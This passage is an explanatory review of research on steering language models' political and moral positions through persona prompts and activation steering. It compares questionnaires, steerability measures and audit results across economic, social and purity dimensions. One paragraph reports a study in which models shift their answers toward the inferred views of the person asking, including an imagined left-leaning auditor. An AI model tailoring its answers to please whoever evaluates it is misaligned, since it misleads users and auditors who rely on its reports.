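# Why some values are easier to shift than others in language models

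## Value dimensions, the questionnaires that measure them, and ways to steer a model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text how to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about politics, morality and religion, among other subjects. A user, or a company that builds a product on the model, can tell it to answer as a socialist, a traditionalist or a citizen of Jordan, and its answers may change. Researchers call this steering.

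A researcher can ask a model, without further instructions, how strongly it agrees with two statements. One is that the government should lower taxes. The other, adapted from a standard psychology questionnaire, is that chastity is a valuable virtue. The researcher then starts a fresh conversation, tells the model to answer as a traditionalist, and asks again. There is no reason to expect the model's agreement to change by the same amount on both statements. A good human actor's answers would probably change by different amounts too, since the word "traditionalist" is a strong clue to someone's views on chastity and a weak one to their views on tax.

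A *value dimension*, or axis, is a scale between two opposed positions, such as economic left and right. Taxes and chastity belong to different dimensions. A model's *baseline* is its score without any persona. *Steerability* is how far, and how accurately, someone can move the model's answers from that baseline towards a requested position. The question is why steerability differs between dimensions.

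A common hypothesis is that economic views move easily while purity, authority and religiosity are hard to shift. This seems plausible at first because, in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models commonly ranked purity last among moral concerns, on the ground that talk of contamination can stigmatise outsiders, and they valued authority only when it was legitimate. But a low ranking is only a starting position. It doesn't show how far a persona could raise the importance a model gives to purity, and it leaves plenty of room for an increase.

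### Four questionnaires

Most of this research uses tests designed for people. One is the Political Compass, a website that dates from 2001. Its founders thought a single left-right scale worked for economics but was misleading for everything else, so they added a second scale for social attitudes. Their example is France's National Front, which commentators call far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialist Party's.

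The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions. The respondent picks one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. The answers are converted into scores between −10 and +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). One proposition is, roughly, that a market is only truly free if somebody keeps big multinationals from forming monopolies. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the site's secret scoring rule in *Navigating the digital spectrum* and found that this item counts towards neither axis.

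8values is another web quiz, with 70 statements and four axes. Its first statement, which CelebrityTypes' *8 Values Political Test* reproduces, is that a balanced budget matters more than welfare for everyone. The axes are economic (equality to markets), diplomatic (nation to globe), civil (liberty to authority) and society (tradition to progress). In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) used a test of this type and called the civil axis "government". Scores are percentages, and on their economic axis 100 is the far left, whereas left-wing scores on the Political Compass are negative.

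The word "social" is ambiguous here. On the Political Compass, the social axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian. Tests like 8values put that contrast on their government axis, where the authority end stands for surveillance and a state that intervenes in private life. The tradition end of their separate society axis stands for a strict moral code and, usually, religion. Only this second type of test can show that someone wants a powerful state but has no interest in religion.

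The Political Compass's social axis may not measure what its label suggests, at least in models. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared it with SapplyValues, a 46-item quiz that scores authority and progressivism separately. Across models, the compass's social score had almost no correlation with the authority score (0.03) but a strong one with the progressive–conservative score (in absolute value, 0.72 in the main results and 0.64 in the abstract). Economic scores from different tests correlated at above 0.9. These correlations describe differences between unsteered models, so they need not hold when one model plays several personas. Still, interpreting a finding about "the social axis" requires knowing which test was used.

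In psychology, moral foundations theory proposes that moral judgment draws on five concerns, one of which is purity. The other four are care (suffering and kindness), fairness (justice and cheating), loyalty (standing by one's group) and authority (respect for rank and legitimate command). *IROTE* (2025) summarizes purity as covering temperance, spirituality and chastity, along with reactions to whatever seems contaminating or degrading. The theory groups care and fairness as the *individualizing* foundations and loyalty, authority and purity as the *binding* ones.

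Graham, Haidt and Nosek wrote the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* to measure all five. The printed sheet has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, and two more that only check whether people are paying attention. Half of the scored items ask how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, such as whether someone was cruel. The other half are statements to agree or disagree with, including the one about chastity. Every rating runs from 0 to 5. According to the sheet, American liberals generally score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives show the opposite pattern.

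These categories overlap. One fairness item is the claim that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot and poor children nothing, which is close to a statement of left-wing economics. One purity item is about whether God would approve of an act. A change in a model's purity score might therefore reflect a change in its answers about religion, sexual morals, or disgust.

Unlike the other three, the World Values Survey is a survey of actual populations. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the survey's seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. Respondents place themselves on a scale from 1 to 10 between making incomes more equal and giving greater rewards for individual effort. They also use ten-point scales to rate how important God is in their lives and how justifiable sex before marriage is. The question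 about greater respect for authority offers only three answers: good, bad, or don't mind.

Researchers often reduce the World Values Survey to two dimensions, which its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how freely people plan their lives apart from obligations to kin.

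The survey is especially useful for testing models because it provides real people's answers for comparison. If a model answers as a Jordanian, a researcher can compare its answers with those of Jordanians, whereas nobody has measured a correct score for "a hardline authoritarian". The survey also covers income equality and God on scales of the same length. The Political Compass has no purity score and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no economic score, so using the two together to test the common hypothesis means comparing shifts on different scales.

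### Where a model's answers come from, and how to change them

Developers build language models in two broad stages. In *pre-training*, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The text amounts to a sizeable share of what people have put online. Predicting the next line of a sermon or a trade union leaflet requires some grasp of what such texts usually contain, though nobody gives the model opinions at this stage. The result is a *base model*, which can continue text in many voices.

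In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They show it examples of good answers, reward it for answers that human or automated judges prefer, and at some companies have it criticise its own drafts against written principles. They aim for helpfulness, safety and a certain style, but the model's political or moral leanings may also shift. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind most people use.

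Comparing a base model with its tuned version should show what post-training changed, but base models often ignore the requested answer format. Sakhawat and colleagues therefore took whichever permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability. They could test the base versions of only two of the models they studied, both from Meta's Llama 3 family, because companies rarely give outsiders access to base models.

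The easiest way to steer a finished model is a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a particular person or as someone with particular views. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, told each model to role-play one of 100 described personas and gave it a single item from the moral questionnaire. The model had to begin with a number from 0 to 5 and then explain its answer. Bućan and colleagues put their personas in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. These personas were 70 to 250 words long, written in the second person ("You believe..."), and covered four directions (economic left and right, socially libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths from moderate to extreme. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) also varies the strength of its prompts, using two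 levels of intensity on either side of a value.

Persona prompts differ widely in how much they reveal about the persona's views. Bućan and colleagues' most extreme economic leftist regards all wealth as structural theft, so that persona's view of privatisation is easy to infer. The prompt "Answer as a citizen of Jordan" states no opinion, and the model must fill in the views from its training. Debevc and colleagues also used *compound personas*, which state positions on two dimensions at once, such as economically left and authoritarian.

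*Activation steering* skips the instruction and changes the model's internal state. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers look for a direction in that space that separates, say, texts expressing a value from texts expressing its opposite. They then add a multiple of that direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of numbers, v the direction, and α the strength of the push. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) applies steering of internal representations to twelve Chinese social values, including equality, and keeps α at 1 for every value and language to keep the comparison fair.

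Some evidence suggests that such directions exist for these dimensions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a simple linear readout could recover moral foundations from activations, especially in the middle layers. Bućan and colleagues cite a similar result for political ideology. Reading a value from the activations is easier than controlling it, though, and steering along a direction that identifies talk about purity won't necessarily change the model's answer about chastity. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

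### Where models start

Most models that researchers have audited start out economically left and socially liberal. Sakhawat and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to 26 models available in late 2025, ten times each and without a persona. All 26 scored left of centre on economics, and 25 scored on the libertarian side of the social axis. The exception was Cohere's Command R, which was slightly authoritarian at +0.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest from the centre, at −6.5 on the economic axis and −7.8 on the social one. When seven more models that the team used to test the effect of rewording are included, 31 of 33 fall in the libertarian-left quadrant.

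The other two quizzes in the same audit gave slightly different results. xAI's Grok 4, barely left of centre on the Political Compass, scored slightly on the market side in 8values and on the right in SapplyValues. All 26 models were on the progressive side in both quizzes, so that finding looks solid. The results on authority were less consistent. On SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 scored on the authority side, mostly by a point or two, even though nearly all of them counted as libertarian on the Political Compass. These models can safely be called "socially liberal" in the sense of progressive, but it is doubtful that the term fits if it means hostile to authority.

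Baselines also depend on how the questions are asked. Debevc and colleagues tested eight smaller models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other factors, and the coordinates shifted noticeably. Most of the models still leaned libertarian-left on average, so the direction seems more trustworthy than any exact coordinate.

Costa and colleagues report the average moral foundations ratings of 15 models without a persona. The questionnaire's scoring sheet lists totals for the average politically moderate American, and dividing these totals by six puts them on the same scale as the models' ratings.

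| Foundation | Moderate American | 15 models, no persona |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.37 | 4.11 |
| Fairness | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Loyalty | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Authority | 2.75 | 2.55 |
| Purity | 2.10 | 1.95 |

On average, the models and moderate Americans both rate purity lowest, by nearly the same amount. The models differ from moderate Americans in rating care and fairness more highly. Purity ratings vary widely between individual models. GPT-4.1 gave purity 0.98, while GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, gave it 3.52.

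*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports more partisan results. Compared with a representative sample of US adults, most of the models tested overvalued the foundations that liberals favour and undervalued those that conservatives favour, though the author calls the results preliminary because the samples of questions and answers were small. The study used moral dilemmas instead of the questionnaire, which may explain some of the disagreement. A dilemma can force a choice between foundations, whereas a respondent to the questionnaire can rate all five highly.

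A typical model already leans progressive on the society axis, so it has to shift further to answer as a traditionalist than as a progressive. This difference would exist even if the model resisted neither request.

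## What it means for one dimension to be easier to move than another

Researchers measure steerability in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of dimensions in opposite orders. Suppose a model answers questions on two invented axes, C and D, each scored from 0 to 100. Its baseline is 50 on C and 20 on D. When a persona prompt tells it to answer as a member of some group, its scores rise to 80 on C and 35 on D. The model moved 30 points on C and 15 on D, so C looks twice as easy to move.

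But suppose the real members of that group score 60 on C and 70 on D in a survey. On C, the model started 10 points away from them, moved past them and ended 20 points away. On D, it started 50 points away and ended 35 away. By this standard, the prompt made the model worse on C and better on D.

| | Axis C | Axis D |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 20 |
| Score after the prompt | 80 | 35 |
| Human group | 60 | 70 |
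| Displacement | 30 | 15 |
| Gap to the group before the prompt | 10 | 50 |
| Gap to the group after the prompt | 20 | 35 |
| Gain in agreement | −10 | +15 |

Which ranking matters depends on the purpose. A company worried that a system prompt could push its chatbot to an extreme should look at displacement. A pollster who wants a model to stand in for Jordanians should look at the gain in agreement, because a large displacement doesn't help if it overshoots their views.

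### Distances, and why to prompt in both directions

Let b be the baseline, s the steered score and t the requested end of the scale. Then:

displacement = |s − b|

remaining distance = |t − s|

Displacement is how far the prompt moved the model, and remaining distance is how far the model still is from the target. If the model moves from its baseline b towards the target t, the two add up to |t − b|. A model that starts further from the target can therefore have both a larger displacement and a larger remaining distance. Bućan and colleagues found this with economic personas, where right-wing personas moved models further than left-wing ones but left them further from the requested end.

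A safer comparison uses two opposite personas, such as a socialist and a free-market advocate. The lower of the two scores is s₁ and the higher is s₂.

span = s₂ − s₁

If the baseline b lies between s₁ and s₂, the two displacements are b − s₁ and s₂ − b. They sum to s₂ − s₁, so their average is half the span and does not depend on b.

For example, suppose that on each of two axes one persona takes the model to 10 and the opposite persona takes it to 90. The baseline is 30 on the first axis and 60 on the second. Someone who tried only the upward persona would measure displacements of 60 and 30 and conclude that the first axis is twice as easy to move, but this difference comes entirely from the baselines. The downward persona gives displacements of 20 and 50, so the average over both directions is 40 on each axis, half the span of 80.

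The shortcut fails if both personas land on the same side of the baseline. With a baseline of 30 and landing points of 50 and 90, average displacement is 40 but half the span is 20. Span is the better measure in that case because it captures only the effect of the choice of persona.

Baselines also differ in how often models give the neutral answer, which has little to do with left and right. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave it to 81.6% of the questions in Bućan and colleagues' audit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 6.4%. For a model like Qwen3.6 Max Preview, displacement partly measures the change from expressing no opinion to expressing one.

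### Counting answers

A score near the middle of an axis can come from mild answers or from strong answers that cancel out, so Debevc and colleagues also looked at the Political Compass items one by one. For each item, they noted which side the model's most probable answer favoured.

directional agreement = items answered towards the requested side ÷ all items on that axis

Two of the four permitted answers lie on each side, so a model that ignores the content of the propositions should score 0.50. But on the social axis, agreement counts in one direction on 12 of the 43 items and in the other on 31, so a model that always gave the same answer could score 0.72. To correct for this, Debevc and colleagues computed the score separately for the two sets of items and averaged the results, which brings such a model back to 0.50. The 18 economic items split evenly, so they needed no correction.

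The smallest model tested, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre of the compass under every persona. Its directional agreement was about 0.50 in every condition, so there was no sign that it was responding to the propositions at all, and its position is not evidence of firm moderate views. By contrast, when Gemma 3 27B was told to answer as a centrist, its economic answers mostly became weaker without changing direction. The share that were strong fell from 0.61 to 0.21, while the share that pointed left fell only from 0.71 to 0.64.

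Directional agreement also has limits. It counts a mild yes as much as a strong one, and it records where the answers ended up, not how far they moved. Gemma 3 27B scored almost the same on the economic axis as a left libertarian (0.84) and as a right libertarian (0.85), even though the right-wing persona had changed far more answers. Without a persona, 71% of its economic answers already pointed left and only 29% pointed right.

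### Comparing many personas at once

Costa and colleagues used 100 personas instead of two opposite ones and measured susceptibility with a standard deviation. Let μ(p,q) be the average rating a model gives item q when it plays persona p, and let m(q) be the average of those ratings over all P personas.

τ(q) = √[ (1/P) Σₚ (μ(p,q) − m(q))² ]

S = average of τ(q) over all items

With only two personas, τ(q) would be half the span on that item, so susceptibility is closely related to span. It uses neither a baseline nor a target, so a model that rated purity low when playing nuns and high when playing libertines would get the same score as one that did the reverse. The score also depends on which personas are in the set. Purity would probably look very movable across a hundred personas who differ mainly in how devout they are, but might not across a hundred who differ in income.

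A model whose ratings vary a lot at random is not necessarily easy to steer. Costa and colleagues asked each question ten times per persona and measured susceptibility by comparing the average ratings across personas. They measured the variation within each persona separately, and call its inverse *robustness*. Across their 15 models, susceptibility and robustness had almost no correlation (−0.03). The most robust model was about 33 times as robust as the least robust, while the most susceptible was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least susceptible.

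Another measure is the share of variance due to the prompt:

share = variation between prompts ÷ total variation in scores

In Bućan and colleagues' audit, the prompt accounted for 96% of the variation on the government axis, 93% on society, 92% on the diplomatic axis and 88% on economics. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% on any axis. These shares don't measure how far the models moved, so they can't show that economics is the hardest axis to move. If every model moved by the same two points, the prompt's share would be close to 100%.

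The economic figure is lower mainly because the models differed more in how they responded to the same persona. Bućan and colleagues estimated that these differences account for 8% of the variation on economics and 5% on society. Together with the shares for the prompt and the model, that explains about 99% of the variation on each axis.

The shares of variance also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. Bućan and colleagues wrote personas to cover the ideological range, and they acknowledge that this choice partly explains the prompt's high share. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, so their finding that the model's identity explained more than 90% of the variance is compatible with Bućan and colleagues' result.

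### Movement towards real people

The last row of the invented example has a direct counterpart in research. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey to four models, in 13 combinations of language and country. They compared each answer with those of the people surveyed in that country.

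gain in agreement = gap before prompting − gap after prompting

The gaps run from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered answers, the gap is the average distance people's answers would have to move along the scale to match the model's answer.

A model cannot get closer to a group by more than it has moved, so the gain can never exceed the displacement, and it is often much smaller. When asked how someone from the country would answer, GPT-5.4 moved by 0.261 on average and gained 0.073, or 28% of its movement. On the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 0.209 and gained only 0.019. When told to answer as if it came from the country, GPT-5.4 moved by 0.193 and gained 0.031, or 16%. When the prompt only mentioned the user's country, Qwen3-235B moved by 0.169 and finished 0.007 further from the people surveyed than it had started. Even when asked to predict other people's answers, Qwen3-235B moved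 away from respondents in the United States, Great Britain and Canada.

Gain also depends on the baseline. The model had 50 points to make up on axis D but only 10 on axis C. Gain is further limited by disagreement within the population, because each model gave a single answer per question. When a country is evenly split on a question, any single answer leaves some gap, so a dimension on which people mostly agree offers more room for improvement.

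### An index that tries to allow for the baseline

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2025) included the baseline in their measure of steerability. They concluded that many models of the time had limited steerability, partly because their baselines were skewed and partly because they were easier to steer in one direction than the other.

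Their 32 persona dimensions came from a collection of short statements published by the AI company Anthropic, and ranged from agreeableness to moral nihilism. To steer a model, Miehling and colleagues listed one or more statements in the system prompt as principles that it abides by. They then showed it other statements from the same dimension and asked whether it would say them, yes or no. Each dimension had 100 statements for steering and 200 for testing in each direction. The score was the estimated probability that an answer would express the trait. In simplified form, the index is:

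steerability index = (remaining distance before − remaining distance after) ÷ full length of the scale

This subtraction is the same as the one for the gain in agreement, except that the end of the scale replaces the human group. An index of 1 means the prompt moved the model from one end of the scale to the other, and a negative index means the model moved away from the end the prompt asked for. If the invented prompt had asked for a score of 100, the index would be 0.30 on axis C and 0.15 on axis D.

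Dividing by the full scale makes the index depend a good deal on the baseline, because a model already near one end can't move much further in that direction. The table gives baselines for some of the dimensions and the highest index a perfect prompt could have reached, which is roughly one minus the baseline.

| Category | Dimension | Baseline, range over six models | Highest possible upward index |
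|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Agreeableness | 0.86–0.99 | 0.01–0.14 |
| Politics | Politically liberal | 0.92–0.99 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Politics | Politically conservative | 0.50–0.67 | 0.33–0.50 |
| Ethics | Virtue ethics | 0.83–0.97 | 0.03–0.17 |
| Ethics | Moral nihilism | 0.19–0.41 | 0.59–0.81 |
| Risk | Risk-seeking | 0.39–0.58 | 0.42–0.61 |

No prompt could have raised these models' liberal scores much, but there was plenty of room to lower them. The differences within politics and within ethics are also as large as those between categories. So if a claim that ethics is easier to steer than personality rests on upward indices alone, it may largely reflect which traits the models already had. The two political rows measure separate dimensions, so Llama 3 8B could score 0.99 on the liberal statements and still score 0.58 on the conservative ones.

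These results come from six older models in the Llama 3, Phi-3 and Granite families, all from 2024 or earlier, and Miehling and colleagues noted that more sophisticated models tended to be more steerable. The benchmark also can't settle the common hypothesis about economics and purity, because none of its 32 dimensions is religious and it doesn't separate economic from social politics. Its closest match to the authority foundation is a willingness to defer to authorities, for which the baselines were between 0.63 and 0.78.

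### Side effects

A prompt meant to change one dimension often changes others too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) calls these unrequested changes *side effects*. The paper studies them in text rewriting rather than in values, because simple rules can score a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

The method treats the requested change and the actual change as two arrows from the same starting point. The difference between the arrows has two parts. The part along the requested direction is how much the model did too much or too little, and the part at right angles to it is the side effect. The method divides the first part by the length of the requested arrow and the second by the length of the actual arrow.

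In an example with values, someone asks a model to move 40 points to the right on economics without moving on the society axis. The model moves 30 points to the right and also 30 points towards tradition. It falls short by 10 of the 40 points requested, or 0.25. Its total movement is √(30² + 30²), about 42 points, so its side-effect score is 30 ÷ 42, or 0.71. In the rewriting task, the best median among the Llama 3 models was 0.718, so even the best of them typically moved about as far sideways as in the requested direction.

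When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read without changing their formality, the texts also became more formal. Requests that went against this association, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, produced larger errors than requests that went with it (0.535 versus 0.404). Larger models were better at judging the size of a change but barely better at avoiding side effects, and telling models to leave everything else alone didn't solve the problem. Extra training of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward for hitting the target, cut its average error from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side-effect score stayed about the same (0.147 before and 0.160 after). The score before training looked better than it should have because the model had copied the original text in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects.

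When the target is a value, a side effect is less clearly a fault. A person who became more religious would probably also become stricter about sex before marriage, so a model that changed only its answer about God might be a poor imitation of a believer. *Steering Geometry* (2026) applies this idea to test activation steering, using a psychological theory of how human values relate. Some steering methods shifted related values as the theory predicts, while others hit the requested value about as accurately but shifted related ones unpredictably.

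Side effects can distort a comparison between dimensions even if they are realistic. Bućan and colleagues mainly measure displacement as the straight-line distance across the economic and society axes together. When they replaced a strong left-wing economic persona with an extreme one, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview moved back somewhat on economics, but their combined displacement still grew because their society scores kept changing. This is visible in the separate figures for each axis. Bućan and colleagues note that their audit cannot detect movement outside the axes of its questionnaire, so measuring side effects on purity or religiosity would require other questions.

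## Economic and social positions under political personas

The audit by Bućan and colleagues compares economic and social dimensions most directly, because the same models answered the same questionnaire under personas that differ mainly in their politics. Over two days in May 2026, the team tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Each model answered 70 items in the style of 8values ten times under each of 12 personas and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers. Models had to answer each item with one of five labels, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each persona took a side on either economics or liberty versus authority, and had no leaning on the other.

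A long and forceful prompt might change a model's answers whatever its content. To test this, Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 a 228-word persona with no political views, about as long as the most extreme political ones. The model's position on the economic and society axes shifted by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 under the four most extreme political personas. In this model at least, political content caused nearly all of the shift under those personas.

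All seven models moved a long way. Their average displacement over the 12 personas, on the economic and society axes combined, ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 to 33.3 for Kimi K2. Models that moved a lot on economics didn't always move a lot on society. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved the third most on economics, with an average of 22.1 points, but was among the bottom two on society, with 12.3. The correlation between movement on the two axes was 0.54, which could easily be chance with only seven models.

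Scores on the diplomatic axis (nation to globe) hardly moved, staying close to the centre under every persona. The prompt's share of the variance was still higher there than on economics, which is possible because this share doesn't measure how far scores move. These results don't show that models resist changing their views on foreign affairs, because none of the 12 personas was mainly about nationalism or world government.

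### How the starting point affects the comparison

Displacement and remaining distance rank the two economic personas in opposite orders, as these averages for the most extreme persona in each direction show:

| Persona | Displacement, economic and society axes combined | Remaining distance, one axis only |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 (economic) |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 (economic) |
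| Libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 (society) |
| Authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 (society) |

Bućan and colleagues attribute the economic reversal to the models' starting positions. Six of the seven started left of centre, and the exception, Grok 4.3, was only slightly to the right at 45.8 (on this quiz, 100 is the far left). A right-wing persona therefore had more room to shift their scores.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how far each persona moved the models on economics. The average score was 11.48 under the right-wing persona, whose end of the scale is 0, and 92.15 under the left-wing persona, whose end is 100. The movement on economics alone can't be larger than the combined displacement, which was 51.97 points for the right-wing persona and 37.76 for the left-wing one. The average baseline must therefore lie between 92.15 − 37.76 = 54.4 and 11.48 + 51.97 = 63.5. For any baseline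 in that range, each persona moved the models 79% to 83% of the way to its end of the scale. So the economic scores give no sign that the models followed right-wing instructions more closely than left-wing ones.

The same explanation works less well for the government axis, where 100 is the liberty end. The average baseline was about 56, so the models started close to the middle. The authoritarian persona moved them down 49.9 points, to about 6, which is about nine-tenths of the available distance. The libertarian persona moved them up 29.3 points, to about 85, which is about two-thirds of the available distance. The models moved the requested way in both cases, as Bućan and colleagues stress, but a baseline six points off centre can't account for a 20-point difference in movement.

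The society axis shows no reversal either. The authoritarian persona shifted positions further than the libertarian one and also left them closer to its target. The content of the personas may explain some of this. The authoritarian one describes people as sinful and order as sacred, which suggests a religious traditionalist as well as a believer in a strong state. A libertarian persona suggests the progress end of the axis less strongly, since someone can want the government out of private life and still be devout.

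A model's baseline may not be fixed. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew Research Center questions, and varied only what the person asking said about themselves. When that person claimed to be a conservative Republican, all six models moved right of centre. The share of items on which their answers were closer to Democrats' answers fell by 28 to 62 percentage points.

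Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to identify the default questioner, and the models answered that it was an auditor, a researcher or an academic. When asked which answer such a person would expect, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. A score without a persona may therefore include some adjustment to an imagined left-leaning academic. Displacement depends on that score, which is another reason to compare dimensions by the span between two opposite personas.

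### Economics against two kinds of "social"

The spans below are calculated from the averages that Bućan and colleagues published and do not appear in their paper. The economic and society spans follow from the remaining distances, each measured along a single axis in the audit. The government span is the sum of the two shifts from the baseline, 49.9 and 29.3.

| Axis | Average score under the two opposite personas | Span | Share of variance due to the prompt |
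|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 92.2 (left), 11.5 (right) | 80.7 | 0.88 |
| Government | about 85 (libertarian), about 6 (authoritarian) | 79.2 | 0.96 |
| Society | 72.7 (libertarian), 17.1 (authoritarian) | 55.6 | 0.93 |

The comparison depends on which axis counts as "social". Economic positions move 25 points further than positions on the society axis, but the difference between the economic and government axes is 1.5 points, which is too small to mean anything in averages over seven models. These results therefore give no real support to the claim that economic views are easier to move than views on authority.

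The society result fits the common hypothesis better, though the comparison isn't quite fair. The economic personas argued about wealth and ownership, which the economic axis measures. The authoritarian and libertarian personas were mainly about state control, so their effect on the society axis is partly indirect. The main study had no pair of personas in which one simply favored tradition and the other progress.

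A small follow-up used compound personas that did name positions on the society axis. Every model still covered less of the economic–society plane than it had of the economic–government plane, though for one model the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that models may be somewhat harder to move between tradition and progress than between liberty and authority, even when the prompt asks for such a shift.

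The economic span is also probably a slight underestimate, because five of the seven models gave more left-wing economic answers under the second most extreme left-wing persona than under the most extreme one.

### Three-word labels and older open models

In an earlier experiment, by contrast, the shifts were larger on the social axis. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models 200,000 short synthetic character sketches from PersonaHub, such as one of a retired Olympic luge athlete. Each model first answered the 62 propositions of the Political Compass as each character. It then answered them twice more, once with "a right leaning authoritarian" added to the start of the sketch and once with "a left leaning libertarian".

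The next table gives the average shift from the unlabelled character. Positive numbers are shifts to the right on the economic axis and toward authoritarianism on the social axis. The last two columns, calculated from the published shifts, give the shift under the right-authoritarian label minus the shift under the left-libertarian one.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social | Economic span | Social span |
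|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 | 0.74 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 | 5.26 | 4.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 | −1.24 | 1.76 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 | 0.70 | 2.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 | 5.69 | 9.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 | 6.10 | 8.76 |
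| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 | 7.32 | 9.23 |

The social span is larger than the economic span in six of the seven models, all but Llama 3.1 8B. In the three models with at least 70 billion parameters, the difference is about 2 to 3.5 points on a 20-point scale. Under the right-authoritarian label alone, the social shift is larger in five of the seven models, though for Zephyr the difference is only 0.01 points.

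The compass's scoring rule doesn't seem to explain why most of these models moved further on the social axis than on the economic one. In the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues, changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, while the same change to a social answer moves it by 0.47. A model therefore has to change more than twice as many social answers as economic ones to move the same distance.

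Under the left-libertarian label, three of the small models (Mistral, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr) became more libertarian, as requested, but moved right on economics instead of left. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right under this label than under the right-authoritarian one, which is why its economic span is negative. A possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that "libertarian" is usually associated with free markets in American English and that small models gave this association more weight than the words "left leaning". A left-leaning starting position might leave a model little room to move left, but it can't explain a move to the right.

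The right-authoritarian label usually produced larger shifts than the left-libertarian one. This may be partly because most responses without a label were already on the libertarian left, a baseline effect that also applies to economics in the newer audit. Bernardelle and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1, a commercial model, on 100 of the characters. Both labels moved it in the expected direction, the right-authoritarian one visibly further.

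Positions on the social axis shifted more than economic ones here, whereas views on economics and government shifted about equally in the 2026 audit by Bućan and colleagues. One reason may be the wording. "Authoritarian" is the exact name of one end of the compass's social axis, while "right leaning" is a mild and rather vague description of an economic position. The 2026 audit described economic views in a long paragraph. The models also differ. Those in the table were released between October 2023 and January 2025, and the smaller ones are far weaker than any model in the 2026 audit. Neither study includes a model released in the second half of 2026.

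A separate analysis of the unlabelled characters gives more evidence that economic answers can shift. Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the sketches into 15 themes and compared the groups' answers. Among the history, politics and business themes, most of the largest differences were on economic propositions. For example, business characters were less likely than average to agree that land shouldn't be a commodity, while history characters were more likely to agree. This may reflect what the sketches happen to reveal, since owning a company is a better clue to someone's economic views than to their view of marijuana. Some sketches also explicitly mention political views.

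### An economic advantage that depended on the wording

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that economic positions shifted clearly more than personal ones in one experiment, but not in a later one. They expanded a set of 20 yes-or-no questions, published by the philosopher Jan Clifford Lester in 1996, to 200. Half are about economic freedom, such as whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art, and half are about personal freedom, such as whether all voluntary sports should be legal, however violent. In the original wording, "yes" always means more freedom. The team measured the difference between a model's answers after left-wing steering and after right-wing steering, which is a form of span.

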